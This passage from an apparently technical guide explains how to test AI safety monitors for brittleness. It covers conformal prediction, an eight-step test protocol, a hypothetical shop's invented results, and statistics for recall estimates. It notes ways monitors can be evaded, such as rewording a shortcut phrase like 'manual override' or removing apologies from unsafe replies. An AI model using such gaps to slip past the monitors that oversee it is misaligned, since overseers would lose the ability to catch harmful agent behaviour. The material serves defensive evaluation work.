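Conformal prediction replaces the single threshold with a rule that lets the monitor abstain. The operator takes labelled calibration examples, computes 1 minus the probability that the monitor gave to each correct label, and finds the value *q* that about 90% of the results don't exceed. For a new conversation, the monitor keeps every label for which 1 minus the probability is at most *q*. If *q* is 0.6, the monitor keeps only the label "harmful" for a conversation with a 95% probability of harm. For one with a 50% probability, it keeps both labels and sends the conversation to a person. If new conversations come from the same source as the calibration examples, the correct label is among those kept at least 90% of the time, a share called coverage.

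A distribution shift removes that guarantee. Leong's system tries to restore it, without new labels, by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. It estimates the resemblance with a small classifier trained to tell old embeddings from new ones. For DeBERTa, paraphrased requests had cut coverage from 91% to 39.5%, and reweighting raised it to 78.5%. For the other three classifiers, the old and new embeddings were so easy to tell apart that every calibration example got the same minimum weight, so reweighting had almost no effect. The software did not report this failure. Llama Guard lost 71.5 points of coverage on the paraphrased requests and regained only 1.5. On jailbreaks, compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before comparing them raised Llama Guard's coverage from 55.5% to 88.5%.

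A monitor that always kept both labels would have 100% coverage without classifying anything, so high coverage doesn't necessarily mean useful decisions. Leong did not measure how often the adjusted system abstained. The calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful, so no weighting could have made up for the lack of harmful calibration examples. After an alarm, an operator still has to label some of the new traffic to find out whether to move the threshold or replace the monitor.

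## What tests would expose a brittle monitor before it is used?

Eight tests, run in order, would expose most of the failures described in the earlier sections. No single test is enough, because a monitor can fail one and pass the other seven. The costs below are rough estimates for a team that already has a labelled dataset.

| Step | Failure it exposes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the fine-tuned monitor with the same base model under a prompt, and with the strongest affordable prompted model | Training that adds little, or a gain that comes from model size | Prompt writing, and running the larger model |
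| 2. Hold out whole datasets, harm types and time periods | Recognising the source of the data instead of the harm | One more training run for each group |
| 3. Search for leaks and relabel a sample by hand | Test cases the monitor has already seen, and wrong labels | A few days of expert reading |
| 4. Fix the threshold on safe data, then report recall and false positives for each new domain | Score drift, and averages that hide a bad domain | Labels in every domain |
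| 5. Add unfamiliar but harmless data | Flagging whatever looks new | Collecting and checking the data |
| 6. Paraphrase the prompt, change the policy and swap the question | Ignoring the prompt, or reacting to its wording | New labels for each changed policy |
| 7. Edit out suspected shortcuts | Verdicts that depend on a surface feature | Model calls, and a human check of the edits |
| 8. Plot many models before claiming effective robustness | Mistaking a low ID score for robustness | Dozens of trained models |

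In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers, look up orders and issue refunds. The shop fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 labelled transcripts as a monitor to flag cases where the agent breaks the rules. On a random sample held out from training, the monitor has an AUROC of 0.99 and catches 96% of harmful transcripts at a 1% false positive rate.

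### Choosing the comparison and the held-out data

Comparing the fine-tuned monitor with a prompted version of the same 8-billion-parameter model shows how much the training added. The larger prompted model is the alternative the shop might use. Both prompts need a small set of labelled examples, separate from the test data, for trying out wordings. Otherwise, the test would compare a tuned monitor with prompts that nobody had refined.

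Exposing a brittle monitor takes harder tests than a random sample. A dataset's official test split is no better than a random one, since the probe in *When Benchmarks Lie* scored almost perfectly on both. A quick first check is to train a second classifier to guess each example's source, as that paper did. If the second classifier succeeds easily, the monitor could also be relying on the source to make its decisions.

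To hold out a harm type such as data theft, a developer retrains the monitor without examples of it, then tests the monitor on them. The result estimates how monitors trained this way will handle the next harm that nobody has labelled. It doesn't measure how well the finished monitor catches data theft, because that monitor has trained on it. The test prompts for prompted models shouldn't mention data theft either. The developer can also test a second prompt that does mention it, to see how much a quick update would help.

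Holding out a later time period catches changes in products and customers. If the transcripts are newer than the base model, they also can't have been in its pretraining data. The shop should also hold out the agent's underlying model, since it will eventually replace that model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges (models that label replies as harmful or not) did worse on replies from models other than the one used to validate them. Moving the threshold did not solve the problem under the shifts it tested.

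### Checking the test data

Developers can use a language model to search for leaks between the training and test data, as Feng and colleagues did, but people should read the matches it finds. Feng and colleagues also compared the lengths and reading levels of the training and test conversations. The ranges overlapped heavily, so a monitor couldn't have identified the test sets by length alone.

Relabelling matters most when a model supplied the labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares a model's labels with human ones to estimate its sensitivity (another name for recall) and its specificity (1 minus the false positive rate). With those two rates, a standard formula corrects the share of harmful cases:

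true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

One of the paper's simulations uses labels with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. At those values, a dataset that is 10% harmful would get "harmful" labels on 36% of its examples, and the formula turns the 36% back into 10%. Without relabelling, a perfect monitor would appear to have a recall of 25%, because it would flag only a quarter of the examples labelled harmful.

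That simulation keeps both rates fixed when the data changes, but the labelling model may itself do worse on unfamiliar conversations. The hand-labelled sample therefore has to include examples from every new domain. It needn't be huge, although *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) reports that *A Coin Flip for Safety* used 6,642 human-verified labels.

### Thresholds and harmless surprises

The team sets each monitor's threshold once, using harmless transcripts that resemble its real traffic, and keeps it for every later test. Choosing a new threshold for each domain would hide the score drift the test is meant to catch, and the team couldn't do it in deployment without labels. *When Benchmarks Lie* found that the best threshold varied widely from one held-out dataset to another. The results should include recall and false positives for each domain, with the worst domain shown next to the average.

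A monitor can achieve high recall on new harms simply by flagging anything unusual. Testing it on harmless text in a new language will reveal this, as it did for Feng and colleagues' detectors of unfamiliar input. So will testing it on harmless text with alarming vocabulary, such as a customer asking how to dispose of a leaking battery. The test set for each new domain should also include harmful examples, because otherwise a monitor that flags nothing in Portuguese will get a perfect score on the Portuguese set.

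### Changing the instructions

Developers can test a monitor by rewording its instructions, which should not change its verdicts, and by changing the rules, which should. Formatting changes alone have moved accuracy by as much as 76 points in evaluations of language models, according to *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026). Some verdicts also change when the same prompt is run twice, so the paper allows for this before attributing changes to the wording. If 4% of verdicts change on a repeat run and 6% change after a paraphrase, only about 2 percentage points are due to the paraphrase.

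Paraphrases don't reveal the overflow and sticking that Martin and Roger found, so the shop also has to test the monitor with a changed policy and an unrelated question. Prompted models need these tests too. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges, some general models and some built for safety. The judges could use new information in the prompt, but they seldom changed their verdicts when it conflicted with their existing standard of safety.

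New labels are the main expense in testing, but one set of 1,476 agent transcripts already has human labels under both a strict and a lenient standard. A tester can switch the monitor's policy between the two standards and know which verdicts should change.

### Editing out a shortcut

The tests so far can show that a monitor fails without showing why. The monitor may be relying on a shortcut, and *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests for shortcuts by removing them from the text.

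1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. The researchers look at examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. If the classifier wrongly predicts the associated label unusually often, the pattern goes on to the next step.
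4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second model checks the label.
5. The researchers compute Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited text) − *p*(label | original text) for each example. The classifier counts as using the pattern if its probability falls by more than 3 points on average and chance is an unlikely explanation.

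The edits matter because a classifier may not use every correlation in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns in MNLI, of which BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on one of the most suspicious patterns, in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", even though the odds of the associated label were ten times higher when that pattern was present.

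They also found ten patterns in the toxic comments of Civil Comments. Six were mentions of groups defined by traits such as religion or race, and the others included derogatory language and frequent use of "you". Both classifiers relied on all ten when the edits could remove several at once. When each edit had to remove only one pattern and keep the others, BERT relied on nine. Derogatory language is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so a person still has to decide which patterns a monitor shouldn't use.

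In an audit of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label. If the other six really did change it, a classifier that responded correctly could shift by up to 6 points on average, twice the cut-off. Small effects are therefore doubtful, and someone should read the edited texts on which the verdict changed. A control edit of similar size that leaves the pattern in place also helps, because rewriting by a language model may itself affect the verdict. The method can't find shortcuts that don't fit in a line of code, such as a general writing style.

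A good first test is to take replies that combine a refusal with unsafe help, remove the apology, and see whether the monitor starts to flag them. *Who Judges the Judges?* notes that guard models may misjudge such mixed replies. Ravuru and Srivastava found that, in a set of human preferences about safety, an apologetic refusal predicted the label with 100% precision. A monitor trained on such data could learn that an apology means safety.

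### Plotting many models

To support a claim about effective robustness, evaluators need to fit a trend to many models and use an in-distribution test set for each source of training data. In one comparison by Shi and colleagues, adding a second in-distribution test set more than halved the average prediction error.

Evaluators should plot models' scores on familiar and new data before fitting a line, because the trend may not be straight. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 image classifiers on each of several datasets in which one group was much larger than another. In a typical setup, the larger group made up 90% of the familiar data and half of the new data. A model that correctly classifies 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one would score 90.5% on the familiar data and 72.5% on the new data. When the training data contained a shortcut,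 the models' scores followed a curve even on probit axes. Along part of some curves, models that did better on the larger group did worse on the smaller one.

### Results for the shop's monitor

These invented results use one threshold per monitor, set at a 1% false positive rate on familiar harmless transcripts.

| Test | Examples | Fine-tuned 8B | Prompted 8B | Large prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
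| Random split: recall | 400 harmful | 96% | 71% | 89% |
| Step 2, data theft held out: recall | 200 harmful | **34%** | 55% | 82% |
| Step 2, following month: recall | 200 harmful | 93% | 70% | 88% |
| Step 3: labels that experts changed | 300 | 3% | same data | same data |
| Step 4, worst of six new product lines: recall | 100 harmful | 91% | 62% | 84% |
| Step 4, same product line: false positives | 1,000 harmless | 1.3% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
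| Step 5, harmless Portuguese chats flagged | 500 harmless | **19%** | 3% | 1% |
| Step 6, verdicts changed by a paraphrase, beyond repeat runs | 500 | 0 points | 4 points | 1 point |
| Step 6, flag removed when the policy allows the action | 150 | 87% | 78% | 93% |
| Step 7, harmful transcripts flagged before and after the edit | 150 | **97%, then 55%** | 72%, then 71% | 90%, then 89% |
| Step 8: effective robustness | three monitors | no claim | no claim | no claim |

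The fine-tuned monitor has the highest score on the random split, but steps 2, 5 and 7 each reveal a fault. Staff wrote most of the harmful training transcripts by hand, and the agent's log in them usually contains the phrase "manual override". In step 7, replacing the phrase with "changed by hand" leaves the agent's behaviour just as harmful, but the monitor then misses almost half the cases. Few of the data-theft transcripts contain the phrase, which may explain the monitor's poor result on them.

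The shop can rewrite those training transcripts, add checked Portuguese conversations, and rerun the failed tests with fresh examples. Until then, the large prompted model is the safer choice, although it catches fewer of the familiar harms and costs more to run.

### How many examples a recall estimate needs

The uncertainty of a recall figure depends on the number of harmful examples, however many harmless ones the test contains. If a monitor catches a share *p* of *n* harmful examples, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval with *z* = 1.96:

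( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

| Harmful examples | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 (90%) | 79% to 96% |
| 200 | 180 (90%) | 85% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 88% to 92% |

The number of harmful examples needed for a margin of *m* is *n* ≈ *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*². A margin of 5 points takes about 140 examples if recall is near 90%, and about 385 if it is near 50%. The shop's 34% recall on data theft has an interval from 28% to 41%, so 200 examples were more than enough to reveal that fault.

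These formulas assume independent examples, which synthetic data often violates. If a model writes 20 versions of each of 50 scenarios, the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

where *k* is the number of versions and *ρ* is the correlation between results on the same scenario. With *ρ* = 0.5, the 1,000 conversations are worth about 95 independent ones.

The threshold is uncertain too. If the shop sets it at the second-highest score among 200 harmless transcripts, the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.8%. If it uses the twentieth-highest score among 2,000, the range narrows to between 0.6% and 1.5%.

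The recall measured in a monitor's worst domain is usually too low, because it is the lowest of many noisy estimates. If a monitor's true recall is 80% in each of ten domains and each has 50 harmful examples, the lowest measured recall will typically be about 71%. Testing the monitor on a second sample from that domain will show whether the weakness is real.

Finding harmful examples in live traffic is slow. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, someone would have to read about 200,000 to find 200. Reading only the flagged conversations is much quicker, but it can't measure recall because the missed cases are in the conversations that weren't flagged.

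### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labeling new data is a large part of the protocol's cost, but operators can estimate some classifiers' accuracy without those labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer. When the networks' in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracies fell along a line, the pairs' ID and OOD agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. An operator can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels on the new data, and use it to predict OOD accuracy.

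1. Train at least three classifiers for the same task.
2. For each pair, measure agreement on familiar and on new data, and fit probit(OOD agreement) = *a* · probit(ID agreement) + *b*.
3. Check that the points lie close to the line. If they do, put each classifier's ID accuracy into the same equation to predict its OOD accuracy.

For example, suppose we use only two pairs of classifiers, though a real fit needs more. One pair agrees on 80% of familiar conversations and 60% of new ones, and the other agrees on 90% and 75%. On logit axes, which work about as well, the line through these points has a slope of 0.855 and an intercept of −0.78, the same as in the earlier worked example on effective robustness. A classifier with 85% accuracy on familiar conversations should then score about 67% on the new ones.

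On eight image shifts with a strong linear trend, the better of Baek and colleagues' two versions had average errors between 0.3 and 3.9 points. On two shifts without such a trend, the error was about 5 points. The agreement points were also scattered on those two shifts, which would have warned an operator. The warning isn't fully reliable, because the 3.9-point error occurred on a dataset where agreement lay almost perfectly on a line, but with a different slope from the accuracy line.

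*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the method to fine-tuned language models. Copies of one model that differ only in the order or choice of their training examples agree too much on new data. Starting each copy with a different random classifier head largely fixes this, and so does fine-tuning several different base models. A monitor that answers "1" or "0" has no new head to randomize, so its developers would need different base models. With both kinds of variety, the estimates for a shift between two sets of sentence pairs were off by 2% to 3% of the true accuracy. Using the average agreement as the estimate was off by only 2.5%, so the fitted line added little on that task.

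The method assumes that classifiers make somewhat different mistakes. A shared shortcut breaks this assumption because it leads them to the same wrong answers. Liang and colleagues found that agreement overestimated OOD accuracy when the training data contained a shortcut, which is the case an operator most needs to detect. Feng and colleagues' ensemble of guard models is an extreme example. It used the highest of five scores and still caught 0.0% of the insecure code, so at that threshold all five models agreed on the wrong answer for practically every conversation.

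Agreement between classifiers is a weaker guide to their accuracy when there are only two labels. If two classifiers have the same accuracy *p* and make independent mistakes, they agree on a share *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of the examples, which is 58% whether both are 70% accurate or both are 30% accurate. Monitors that pass almost everything will also agree almost all the time, and because harm is rare in real traffic, even a perfect estimate of their accuracy would provide very little information about recall.

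Agreement is also a poor way to compare prompted monitors with fine-tuned ones, because the 2024 paper found that it doesn't reliably predict the accuracy of models used without fine-tuning. It can also be uninformative for probes. Training a regularised logistic regression to completion on the same data gives the same probe every time, so the copies agree perfectly whether they are right or wrong.

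Disagreement between two monitors is more informative than agreement. When they give different verdicts on a conversation, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of conversations, their average error rate is at least 10%. High disagreement is a reason to start labelling, but an operator shouldn't skip labelling just because the monitors mostly agree.

### Surprises the tester did not choose

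Testers can only hold out harms that somebody has already thought of. The shop could hold out data theft because its staff had written examples of it. The next failure may not resemble any harm on their list, so good results on held-out types are weaker evidence than they seem.

It helps if a separate team writes some of the tests and keeps them from the monitor's developers until the end. Once the developers use the results to adjust the monitor, those tests become tuning data and are no longer useful as secret tests.

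These eight tests don't include anyone trying to defeat the monitor. Recall is an average over a fixed collection of cases, whereas an attacker looks for the ones the monitor misses. A monitor that catches 99% of harmful conversations in every domain may still have a weakness that a determined person can find in an afternoon. Measuring that risk requires separate adversarial testing, in which people or programs attack this particular monitor and adapt to its responses. The operator has to repeat this testing whenever the monitor changes.
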